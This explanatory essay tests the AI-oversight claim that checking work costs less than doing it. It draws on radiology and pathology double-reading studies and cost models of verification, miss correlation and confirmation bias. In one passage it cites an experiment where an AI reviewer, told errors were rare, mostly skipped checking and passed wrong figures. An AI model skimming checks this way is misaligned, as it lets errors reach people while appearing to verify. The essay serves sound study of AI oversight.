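# When Checking an AI's Work Costs Less Than Doing It: Evidence from Radiology and Pathology

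## The claim and the medical evidence that can test it

Scalable oversight is AI researchers' name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that those people could not easily do or judge unaided. Many of these methods assume that judging an answer takes less effort than producing it. If so, someone who could not have written a long computer program in the time available can still supervise the AI that wrote it, by examining the finished program and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject it. This is called checking, or verification. The generation–verification gap is the difference in effort between producing an answer and judging whether it is right.

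How far the claim holds depends a lot on the task. Jan Leike calls it "a very general principle" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defense of OpenAI's research strategy, but *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that checking an AI's statistical analysis can take nearly as much thought as doing the analysis.

A completed Sudoku is close to the best case for the claim. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed, and the solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9. Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving it means trying many candidates against all of those constraints. Checking it means reading the 27 rows, columns and boxes for repeats and confirming that the printed digits are unchanged. That takes a few minutes and no skill at solving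 Sudoku, and a careful checker will catch every error.

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images, often hundreds of them. If a radiologist reports a tumor in the left lung, a second radiologist can check by looking at that spot. But to be sure that a scan reported as normal really is normal, the second radiologist has to search all of it again, which was most of the original work. Similarly, for large Sudoku grids, nobody knows a quick general way to check the claim that a puzzle has no solution.

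Research on visual search helps explain why absence is hard to confirm. People quickly spot an orange item among red and green ones, however many red and green ones there are. But *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* points out that nothing stands out when the target is missing, so the searcher has to decide when to stop looking. Radiologists seem to stop fairly early. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that they inspect only about half of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) before concluding that it contains no lesion, and that 24% to 36% of missed lesions were in areas they had not searched.

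A checker can also look directly at a lesion the first reader missed and still miss it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reviews eye-tracking research that divides missed lesions into three types. In search errors, the radiologist's eyes never land on the lesion. In recognition errors, they rest on it for less than a second. In decision errors, they rest on it for longer, but the radiologist still does not report it. Decision errors are the most common type on chest X-rays in lung cancer screening.

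Radiologists do, however, get through normal scans quickly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in German breast screening, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that an AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Some of that difference presumably comes from the AI picking out the easy cases. Reading time alone also doesn't show how many cancers a reader would catch at that speed, so a fair test of the claim has to measure both how much effort checking takes and how often it catches the error.

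Radiology and pathology (the examination of tissue and cells for signs of disease) allow a better test of the claim than most fields. The work takes skill, and a radiologist has at least four years of specialist training after medical school, according to *What does a radiologist do?*. Missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies both harm patients. Doctors have also long measured how often they disagree with each other. In the late 1940s, researchers comparing four kinds of film for mass tuberculosis screening found that results varied more between readers than between types of film. They recommended that at least two people read every film independently (Geijer and Geijer, 2018, *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*).

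Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observes that almost everything a radiologist or histopathologist does remains available for review, which is less true of most other specialties. Sometimes the disease is found later, which shows who was right. The comparison with AI supervision is imperfect because these doctors mostly check colleagues of similar ability who want the same outcome, whereas an AI system may be more capable than its checker or work against them.

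### From image or slide to signed report

In radiology, a technologist often operates the scanner and a radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist reads why the referring doctor asked for the scan, compares the scan with any earlier ones, goes through the images, and dictates or types a report. The report's two most important parts are the findings, which cover the body area by area, and the impression, a short summary with the likely diagnosis and any advice on further tests.

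When a radiology report does not discuss an area that the scan covers, the radiologist usually looked and found no problem, according to *All About Your Radiology Report*, a guide for patients. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) likewise allows normal reports to be short. This is sensible for the referring doctor, but a checker working from such a report cannot tell whether its writer studied an unmentioned organ, such as the pancreas, or barely looked at it.

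The radiologist then proofreads the report and signs it. This check can miss errors. Brady's own department issued a "verified" report on a big-toe X-ray that contained the phrase "mild metatarsus penis various", presumably because of dictation software. In urgent cases, a preliminary report may go out first. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a radiologist whose final interpretation differs significantly from the preliminary one should tell the treating doctor and document the discrepancy. Researchers can therefore count first answers and corrections using the records of ordinary hospital work.

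A pathologist examines tissue or loose cells from a biopsy, an operation or a body fluid. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, the laboratory usually fixes the tissue in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax, cuts it into very thin slices and stains them on glass slides. The pathologist studies the slides under a microscope, describes the cells, and combines the findings with the patient's clinical information to reach a diagnosis. The doctor typically receives the report within 10 days of the biopsy or surgery. The report gives the definitive diagnosis for cancer, so studies of radiologists often score them against it. But pathologists also disagree with one another. Because laboratories can keep the slides, a second pathologist can re-read the same tissue much later.

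### Four kinds of second look

Geijer and Geijer list about ten ways of arranging a second reading in radiology alone. The important differences are what the second reader sees before deciding and which cases get a second reading.

In an independent second reading, two people interpret the same images without seeing each other's answers. Routine breast screening typically works this way, with arbitration when the readers disagree, although programs vary a good deal in how they arbitrate and what they let readers see. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual arrangement before departing from it. The second reader repeats all of the first reader's work, so the hospital is paying for a fresh judgment and should not expect a saving.

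Seeing the first reader's decision may make a second reader's judgment less independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,119,191 women in England whose mammograms each had two readers. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second for only 34% of the women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not asked for a recall, seeing that decision made practically no difference. Screening centers chose whether to hide decisions, so other differences between centers may explain part of the effect.

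When radiologists review drafts, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) writes a report, and a senior radiologist corrects and signs it. The claim about AI supervision mainly concerns this arrangement, because a reviewer who can rely on a draft might finish sooner than someone starting from nothing. Relying on the draft can also lead the reviewer to repeat its mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used a similar arrangement for 220 women. Second readers received the first reader's marks on the mammograms, made by a radiologist or an AI, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own.

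Some departments re-read only a random sample of cases. *Analysis of the three-year work of a digital pathomorphological laboratory* describes a laboratory where administrators pick 2% of the previous day's cases every day and send them to pathologists who had no part in the original diagnosis. A case passes if two of them agree with that diagnosis. This takes little work and gives a fair estimate of how often the laboratory errs, but it does little for the individual patient, because any given mistake has a 98% chance of not being reviewed.

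The alternative is to check the cases most likely to be wrong. *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading* describes a Dutch group of laboratories in which general pathologists sent difficult or suspicious cell samples to two experts, who read them without knowing the first diagnosis. *Multidisciplinary team meetings and their impact on workflow* reports that hospitals also re-examine images and slides before the meetings at which specialists plan a patient's treatment, and that someone other than the original reader typically does this. Selecting cases puts the effort where the errors are, but only if somebody can tell which cases are doubtful, so it misses mistakes made with full confidence.

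The discrepancy rate also depends on which cases are reviewed. *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* cites a major discrepancy rate of 0.29% from a blinded double review of general surgical pathology. In another study, a treating hospital re-read diagnoses from referring hospitals and found discrepancies that mattered for therapy in 5.5% of them. The two studies also defined a serious discrepancy differently, so neither rate can be used in place of the other.

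### How to score a reading

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have the disease. The prevalence, the share of cases that contain the thing sought, is 1%. One radiologist reads all 1,000 scans with these results:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called abnormal | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Called normal | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls abnormal, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal, here 948 of 990, or about 96%. The positive predictive value is the share of abnormal calls that are correct, here 8 of 50, or 16%. Most of the people whose cases this radiologist calls abnormal are therefore healthy, even though the radiologist is fairly good.

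Overall accuracy is nearly useless at this prevalence. The radiologist gets 956 of the 1,000 scans right, but calling every scan normal would get 990 right. The share of "normal" results that are correct is just as misleading. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a real case in which an AI checked 346 emergency chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. Its normal results were right 99.7% of the time, but only four patients had the condition and the AI missed one of them. Calling all 346 normal would have been right 98.8% of the time.

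In the table, a checker looking for false alarms has 50 scans to read and will find 42, while a checker looking for missed disease has 950 to read and can find at most 2. Whether the second check is worth doing depends on the cost of a reading and the harm of a miss.

Suppose a second radiologist reads the same 1,000 scans independently and makes the same number of each kind of error, though not all on the same scans. Both flag 7 of the diseased cases and 25 of the healthy ones. They disagree on 36 scans, a discrepancy rate of 3.6%. The first radiologist is wrong on 18 of those and the second on the other 18. They agree and are both wrong on another 26 scans, including one case of disease that both miss. The discrepancies therefore expose 18 of the first radiologist's 44 errors. These numbers are invented, but they are close to those of the English screening program. First readers there wanted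 to recall about 5% of women, the two readers disagreed on 3.57% when the second could not see the first's decision, and screening found cancer in 0.86%.

Brady prefers "discrepancy" to "error" for this reason, and because many disagreements are reasonable differences of opinion. In one study Brady cites, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans, half of which they had reported themselves. They had major discrepancies with other people's reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

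Researchers decide who was right by using a reference standard, the result they treat as the truth. If the readers recall a woman, a biopsy usually shows whether she has cancer. If they send her home, researchers have to wait to see whether cancer appears, and the length of the wait varies between studies. Cooper and colleagues counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening as possible misses, while the Taiwanese analysis *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program* used 12 months. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, screening 22,673 women found 115 cancers, and another 15 were found within a year of a mammogram judged unsuspicious, so screening caught 88% of the cancers counted. A longer wait would add more misses, but some of them would be tumors that were too small to see on the day of the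 scan.

Studies that cannot wait to learn a patient's outcome often ask a panel of experts to look again, but experts who know the outcome are poor judges of what a reader should have seen. Brady cites a 1993 review of earlier mammograms from women who were later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers identified signs of cancer in 41% of the images when they did not know about the later findings and in 75% when they did.

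## What a check costs and when it pays

Once a hospital has an AI that can report scans, it can keep its radiologist doing the work, send out the AI's reports unchecked, or have the radiologist check each AI report first. All three options take some time and let some errors through. The easiest way to compare them is to express both the time and the errors as minutes of the radiologist's time per case.

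| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Cost of doing the work without AI | 10 minutes |
| h | Human error rate | 3% |
| e | AI error rate | 5% |
| V | Cost of checking one AI report | 4 minutes |
| s | Detection rate of the check: the share of the AI's errors that the checker catches | 70% or 30% |
| f | Share of correct AI reports that the checker wrongly flags | 2% |
| R | Cost of handling one flag | 5 minutes |
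| L | Loss from one escaped error, an error that gets through and takes effect | 200 minutes |

These inputs are invented. In practice, L is the hardest to set. Here it means that preventing one escaped error is worth 200 minutes of a radiologist's time, but reasonable people would disagree widely about that value for a missed cancer.

If the radiologist does the work, each case takes D + hL, which is 10 minutes of reading plus a 3% chance of losing 200 minutes, or 16 minutes on average. The AI's running cost is small enough to ignore, so an unchecked AI report loses only eL, an average of 10 minutes, to errors. The AI makes more errors than the radiologist, but the extra errors add only 4 minutes per case, and skipping the reading saves 10.

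Now suppose the radiologist checks 1,000 AI reports, which takes 4,000 minutes, and catches 70% of the errors, or 35 of 50. The radiologist also flags 19 of the 950 correct reports. Handling all 54 flags takes 270 minutes, at 5 minutes each, and the 15 missed errors add 3,000 minutes. The total is 7,270 minutes, or 7.27 per case. In symbols, the time per case is V + (es + f(1 − e))R + e(1 − s)L.

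| Option | L = 200 | L = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist does the work | 16 | 70 |
| Unchecked AI | 10 | 100 |
| Checked AI, s = 70% | 7.27 | 34.27 |
| Checked AI, s = 30% | 11.17 | 74.17 |

When L is 200, a check that catches 30% of errors is worse than no check. When L is 2,000, the check is better than no check, but it would be better still for the hospital to have the radiologist read the scans.

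Subtracting one formula from another shows what decides each comparison. Checking beats sending the reports out unchecked when

es(L − R) > V + f(1 − e)R

Each error caught saves L and costs R to handle, and those savings have to cover the checking time and the false alarms. In the example with L at 200, that requires s to be above 42%. Checking beats doing the work when

D − V − (es + f(1 − e))R > (e(1 − s) − h)L

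The left side is the time saved and the right side is the loss from any extra errors. If s is 70%, 1.5% of checked reports go out wrong, half the radiologist's error rate, so checking is both faster and safer. If s is 30%, 3.5% go out wrong. Checking then saves 5.83 minutes per case but adds one error in every 200 cases, which is worthwhile only if L, the loss from one error, is less than about 1,170 minutes. As L grows, the time saved matters less, and the minimum share of the AI's errors that the check must catch to be worth using rises toward 1 − h/e, here 40%.

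With s at 30%, unchecked AI is the best option if the loss from an error is less than about 280 minutes, checked AI is best between 280 and 1,170, and the radiologist is best above that. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They show that a worker who rationally weighs time against errors will jump from one option to another when checking ability changes slightly, so two people of nearly equal skill may work in completely different ways. They also point out that the person doing the checking may lose less from an error than the employer does. In the example, a radiologist with s at 30% who puts the loss from an error at 200 minutes would skip the check, even if the hospital puts it at 1,000 minutes and wants the check done.

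*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that skimming AI-written software can be rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful, because a real check takes far more effort than clicking "approve". It cites research in which participants engaged more when checking was easier or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. They counted a reading as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right working alone, at 172.5 seconds per case, and 15 right with the AI's output, at 116.8 seconds. The AI alone got 14 right. From these results they infer that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. They offer this estimate only as an illustration, since it depends on a one-case difference between the clinician's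 score with the AI and the AI's score alone.

The formulas count all errors as equally harmful. They also count every flagged report as correct in the end, although a checker sometimes changes a report that was right.

### When errors are rare

The checker spends time V on every case but catches an error in only a fraction es of them, so the checking time per error caught is V/(es). Suppose a check takes 2 minutes (V) and catches 70% of errors (s). If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases (e), the radiologist spends 71 minutes checking for every error caught. If the AI improves and is wrong in only 0.4% of cases, the same check takes 714 minutes per error caught.

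If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, checking the AI's work is better than using it unchecked only when this cost is less than L − R. With L at 200 and R at 5, the check is worth doing at the 4% error rate but not at 0.4%. With L at 2,000, it is worth doing at both rates.

A low L can make checking pointless even when errors are common. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), an AI reviewer checked code changes before automatic tests ran. On average, the review added 5.6 seconds for each good change and saved 8.8 seconds for each faulty one, because the reviewer could stop it before the tests. The review saved time only if more than about 39% of the changes were faulty. The threshold is so high because faulty changes that the reviewer missed still went through the tests, whereas a patient whose cancer a radiologist misses may not be tested again for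 years.

So far V and s have been separate inputs, but someone who checks for longer will usually catch more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, links them with a formula from search theory:

s = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute of checking catches less than the one before. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, assumes a repair takes 10 minutes, and counts an uncaught error as 600 minutes lost. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 0.85%. The best check lasts about 9 minutes if the rate is 5% and about 4 minutes if it is 2%.

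In both cases, 0.85% of the outputs go out wrong. As the AI gets better, a checker who responds sensibly spends less time checking and lets through just as many errors, until the AI is so good that nobody should check it. This exact equality depends on the detection formula, which assumes that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find any error. That assumption doesn't fit a radiologist who looks straight at a lesion and decides it is harmless. Even so, hospitals that use a better AI may not see fewer errors reach patients if the people checking it relax at the same time.

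A checker who overestimates the AI does worse. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per case, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Finding out the true error rate also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a hospital would need 352 reports in a row without an error, checked by an auditor able to notice one.

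### Why some checks cost nearly as much as the work

Checked AI work takes at least V, so AI can speed up the work by at most D/V, or 2.5 times in the running example. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations and estimated the savings if an expert reviews the AI's output and redoes the task when the output is unsatisfactory. Lijo notes that the study's experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one. If they reviewed everything, even an instant and perfect AI would make them only 3.7 times as fast. The 109 minutes is actually the time graders took, and the savings estimate assumes that reviewers catch every failure.

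In radiology, V depends on what the checker has to confirm. The checker can confirm "there is a nodule here" by looking at that spot, but confirming "nothing else is wrong" requires a whole new search of the image.

Suppose an AI report lists two findings and a radiologist needs half a minute to confirm each. This one-minute check can catch errors of commission, which are unsupported findings that the AI put in. It will rarely catch errors of omission, which are findings that the AI left out. If 70% of the AI's errors are omissions, s will be about 30% at best, however careful the radiologist is. Suppose that searching the whole scan again raises V to 8 minutes and s to 80%. These numbers are invented too, and the other inputs stay as before:

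| Option | L = 200 | L = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the listed findings | 8.17 | 71.17 |
| Search the whole scan again | 10.30 | 28.30 |
| Radiologist does the work | 16 | 70 |

If errors do little harm, the quick check is best. If they do serious harm, the full search is far better, but it saves less than 2 of the radiologist's 10 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage comes from letting through errors in 1% of cases instead of 3%. The full search is in effect a second reading, which may be worth having but is poor evidence that checking is easier than doing the work.

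V also depends on how the first worker presents the work. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that scientific papers are laborious to check because each new reviewer has to figure out from the prose which evidence supports which claim. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", which breaks the argument into small claims and links each one to its evidence. An AI that marks each finding on the image does something similar for a radiologist, but it can't do this when it reports no findings.

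Local evidence helps only if the checker looks at it. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures that it could look up in a company's filings. When the reviewer knew that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it let no errors through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it mostly didn't look, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever the reviewer opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Radiologists can't count on this, because a faint lesion is much harder to recognize than a wrong number.

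Making a check faster doesn't necessarily make it better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster (a lower V in the formula) and felt more confident, but their accuracy (s) did not meaningfully change.

### When both readers miss the same things

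Even a full second search can fail if the checker tends to miss what the first reader missed. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

0.2 × 0.2 + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

When ρ is 0.5, both readers miss 12% of cancers. The second reader then catches only 40% of the cancers that the first missed, compared with 80% if their misses are independent. The second reader's sensitivity when working alone is the same in both cases, so it can greatly overstate how well that reader will check someone else's work.

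Misses can be correlated even if the readers never communicate, because some cancers are harder to see than others. If two-thirds of cancers are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reader independently misses 60% of the rest, then each reader misses 20% overall and both miss 12%, as above. Adding a third reader of the same kind would reduce the joint misses only to 7.2%, whereas three readers whose misses were fully independent would all miss the same cancer 0.8% of the time.

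A weaker reader with different blind spots can therefore be a better checker. Someone who misses 40% of cancers, independently of the first reader, would catch 60% of the cancers the first reader missed. This is one reason to pair a radiologist with an AI, provided the AI didn't learn radiologists' blind spots by training on their reports.

### A model of checking across the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, ask what happens when AI can do most tasks cheaply but people still have to check the results. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They give every task a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

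cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time until the truth comes out. It may be milliseconds for a faulty line of code and years for an investment. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. A task is cheap to automate if the AI costs less than the human wage, and affordable to verify if the cost of verifying it is within a fixed budget. This gives four zones:

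| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow because computing power can expand quickly but human experience can't. Experience may even shrink if AI takes over the junior work through which people become expert checkers. Companies will be tempted to use AI to check AI, which is cheap enough for almost any budget. The paper warns that this creates false confidence if the two systems have the same blind spots. This is the correlation problem again, although the paper simply assumes that the penalty for it is large.

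Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter about AI research, enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that its formal economics was there more for show than to support the argument. The biggest of several serious weaknesses in the verification formula is that it has no detection rate, so a task counts as verified once the check is affordable. In the running example, one check catches 70% of errors and another catches 30%, but both take 4 minutes. The formula would rate them equally, even though the weaker one can be worse than no check.

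The feedback delay is also an odd measure of the cost of checking. The formula assigns a much higher cost to verifying a normal mammogram than a suspicious one, because the truth about a normal one may take years to emerge. Yet a second radiologist can read it in well under a minute. The paper's defense is that the checker stays responsible for as long as an error could still surface. That responsibility is a real burden, but the claim about AI supervision concerns the effort of judging an answer, not the risk the checker carries afterward.

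The core model takes wages and the verification budget as given, and the paper only sketches what happens when they change. The model's main prediction is that, with a fixed wage, losing experienced people makes checking more expensive. But in one of the extensions, experts' wages rise faster than their experience. The same formula then makes the most experienced checkers the most expensive, so losing experience would make checking cheaper.

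## Second readings of X-rays and scans

A 1947 study meant to compare types of X-ray film also exposed disagreement among the people reading them. The US Veterans Administration held at least two chest X-rays for every soldier and wanted to know which format was best for finding tuberculosis. Lysen's history of this research, *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, reports that in the 1947 study and a 1949 follow-up by the radiologist Henry Garland, readers differed from each other in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. Brady gives a lower figure for disagreement between readers in 1949, 10–20%. Garland warned that doctors were probably telling some sick people every day that their chests were clear. Highly experienced radiologists who re-read a set of films varied just as much.

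In 1950, Garland's collaborator J. Yerushalmy found that a second independent reading, by another radiologist or by the same one later, reduced errors. He argued that it would also save money, because a missed case of tuberculosis cost far more than an extra reading. Most later studies supported him, but in 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country was still ignoring the idea.

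Lysen cautiously offers several explanations. A second reading could nearly double the workload, and as late as 1969 the radiologist William Tuddenham wrote that it had never looked economically feasible in routine practice. Hospitals could have used cheaper readers, since the Dutch researcher W. R. Griep found that a pair of inexperienced readers could do about as well as a pair of experienced ones. But radiologists defended diagnosis as work for medical specialists.

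Lysen puts more weight on how the experiments differed from ordinary work. The statistics required two fully independent readings, but doctors at Britain's National Coal Board, which screened miners for black lung disease, remembered the doubtful films even months later. X-ray readers were also already discussing difficult films together, which seemed to reduce inconsistency more than separate readings did.

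Double reading became routine in breast screening, and some countries also use it widely in other areas of radiology. Research from 2012 found that radiologists in Norway requested a second reading for 39% of CT scans and 47% of MRI scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?*. Double reading took up an estimated 20–25% of senior radiologists' working hours, but fewer than 10% of departments recorded the discrepancies it found.

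### How often second readers disagree

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading, excluding those that dealt only with screening or with trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate came from a study in which neuroradiologists re-read 1,081 emergency head CT scans and found four clinically significant errors. Specialists at a children's hospital found the highest rate when they reviewed 773 cases referred by other hospitals. Those cases were probably harder and more likely to contain disease, and many of the first readers were presumably not specialists in children's radiology.

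The discrepancy rate depends about as much on how a study defines a discrepancy as on which cases it includes. When radiologists re-read CT scans of 512 patients with abdominal or pelvic injuries, they disagreed with the first report in 30% of cases but changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. When a cancer hospital re-read scans from elsewhere, it had major disagreements in 17% of cases and changed treatment in 3%. Studies also differ in whether the second reader sees the first report. Geijer and Geijer cite an earlier review of CT studies that found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases, and in fewer when the second reader saw the first report. They decided that the studies differed too much for a pooled average to be meaningful.

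The rate of discrepancies found also varies with the checker's expertise. In one American hospital, radiologists reviewed CT reports that non-specialists had written after hours. Core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of reports, while colleagues who only partly belonged to the division found them in 2.0%. Either the specialists caught more errors or they objected more readily.

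When a specialist disagrees with the first reader, it is usually hard to tell who is right, because most studies treat the specialist's reading as the reference standard. Two studies had independent evidence for some of these disagreements, and it favored the specialist in 84% of the neuroradiology cases and 90% of the pediatric ones. Geijer and Geijer conclude that hospitals might do better to have a specialist do the first reading than to add a second reader.

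None of these discrepancy rates gives s, the share of errors that the checker catches, because nobody knows how many errors both readers missed. Some of the studies do have a separate reference standard, such as colonoscopy, and report sensitivity for one reader and for two independent readers. If a finding counts when either reader reports it, s follows from the difference:

| Examination | One reader's sensitivity | Two readers' sensitivity | Share of first reader's misses that the second catches (s) |
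| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray for lung cancer | 33% | 46% | 19% |
| CT for lung nodules | 50% | 63% | 26% |
| Barium X-ray of the colon | 68% | 82% | 44% |
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 55% |

If the readers' misses were independent, the last column would equal the first column of percentages. It is well below that in every row, and the implied correlation between the readers' misses (ρ) is between about 0.3 and 0.5. All the studies except the one of breast MRI are small, but they all suggest that a second radiologist catches a good deal less of what the first one missed than the second's own sensitivity would predict.

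Counting either reader's findings also produces more false alarms. Specificity fell by 5 to 7 percentage points in the three studies that reported it. A third reader can limit this. In a 1978 study of chest X-rays, the most effective method was to have a third radiologist read the image whenever two others disagreed, without telling the third what the dispute was about. This cut errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

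### The 4% and 30% error rates

Radiologists often cite two error rates, both of which Brady takes from the radiologist Leonard Berlin. Radiologists make errors in 3–5% of the studies they report day to day, while retrospective research finds an average error rate of about 30%.

The error rates probably differ mainly because the studies use different denominators. If a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which contain an abnormality, and misses 30 of the abnormalities, the error rate is 30% of the abnormalities but 3% of the scans. Many of the studies with high rates start from patients known to have a disease. For example, researchers who reviewed earlier chest X-rays of people with lung cancer found a false-negative rate of 40%.

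Hindsight can also make errors seem more obvious than they were. In one lung cancer screening study, 90% of the cancers that X-rays detected were visible in retrospect on earlier films, in one case 53 months earlier. The everyday rate, by contrast, understates errors because some missed disease is never found.

Anyone planning a check can use the everyday rate as a rough guide to e, and so to how many reports the checker has to read for each error found. The retrospective rate is a reason to be cautious about s, since a checker with the same training may miss a similar share of the disease.

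### Checking a trainee's report

In many hospitals, a resident reports urgent scans overnight and the treating doctors act on that report. In the morning, a consultant (the British term for a fully qualified specialist) reviews the scan and the report. This review is probably the closest human parallel to checking an AI draft.

Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, examined 993 overnight CT and MRI scans from three weeks in 2022 at a large hospital trust in Nottingham, England. Eleven residents wrote the reports and 48 consultants reviewed them. A radiology resident who had not reported any of the scans then graded the discrepancies:

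| Grade | Meaning | Scans | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Would not alter immediate care | 88 | 8.9% |
| Significant | Could have influenced immediate care, but lasting harm unlikely | 38 | 3.8% |
| Major | Missed critical finding that would change care and might affect the long-term outcome | 18 | 1.8% |
| Total | | 144 | 14.5% |

The two upper grades together make up 5.6% of scans. Neither the resident's seniority nor the time of night made a statistically significant difference, although the senior residents may have taken on harder cases.

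Of the 56 serious discrepancies, 45 were findings that the resident left out of the report, and 11 were findings that the resident reported but misjudged. A consultant who checked only the reported findings could have caught at most about 20% of the discrepancies. This fits Brady's estimate that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are failures to see the abnormality. The true share of omissions may be higher, because the 56 include only errors that the consultants noticed.

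Dean and colleagues reviewed the patients' records two years later and found no documented harm from the discrepancies. This is reassuring about the errors that consultants caught, but the follow-up covered only the scans with discrepancies, so it could not reveal errors that both the resident and the consultant had missed.

Results from other studies of trainees' reports vary widely. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 CT scans and major ones in 6%, almost the same as in Nottingham. In *An Evaluation of the Quality of Plain Radiograph Interpretations by Radiology Trainees*, radiologists disagreed with 31% of 508 X-ray reports, and 10% had major discrepancies. Slides from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2013) describe a study that found major discrepancies in only 2.6% of 11,908 emergency scans. About 93% of those had no significant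 negative effect on the patient.

Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018), in *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology*, studied errors that consultants had not caught, using the 100 most recent cases from the discrepancy meetings of a specialist neuroradiology service. Trainees had written the first report for 18% of the service's scans, but 52% of the errors were in trainee reports that a consultant had checked. By those figures, a checked trainee report was about five times as likely to end up at a discrepancy meeting as a report that a consultant wrote alone.

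Nanapragasam and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. A consultant who has read the trainee's report may look for what it describes and overlook something else visible on the scan. This is plausible, but the study can't separate it from differences between the cases. Out-of-hours scans also produced twice their share of errors, and trainees may have reported many of those scans. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a draft plus a check is automatically safer than one expert working alone.

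### How much time a draft saves

*It is About "Time"* (Al Yassin, Salehi Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2018) compares V and D directly by timing consultants (attendings, in the United States) with and without a trainee's draft. Observers followed radiologists through 358 brain MRIs at an academic practice and recorded how long they spent on each activity. Consultants working alone took an average of 11 minutes per scan, and their total time was not significantly different when they reviewed a trainee's work.

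Attendings looked at the images for about four to five minutes whether or not they had a draft, so they seem to have searched the scan as if nobody had read it before. The draft cut dictation and typing from 4.20 minutes to 2.24. Attendings presumably spent some of their time with trainees on teaching, which isn't needed with an AI. If the saving on typing is the only real difference, V is about 9 minutes and D is 11.

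*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) found a similar ratio in a British lung cancer screening trial. Radiographers, who normally operate the scanners, had trained to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. They marked the nodules they found on each CT scan. A radiologist then accepted, rejected or amended each mark and searched for anything the radiographer had missed. Radiologists took 7.2 minutes per scan with the marks and 9.1 minutes without them. One of the four radiologists saved nearly 4 minutes per scan and another saved almost nothing.

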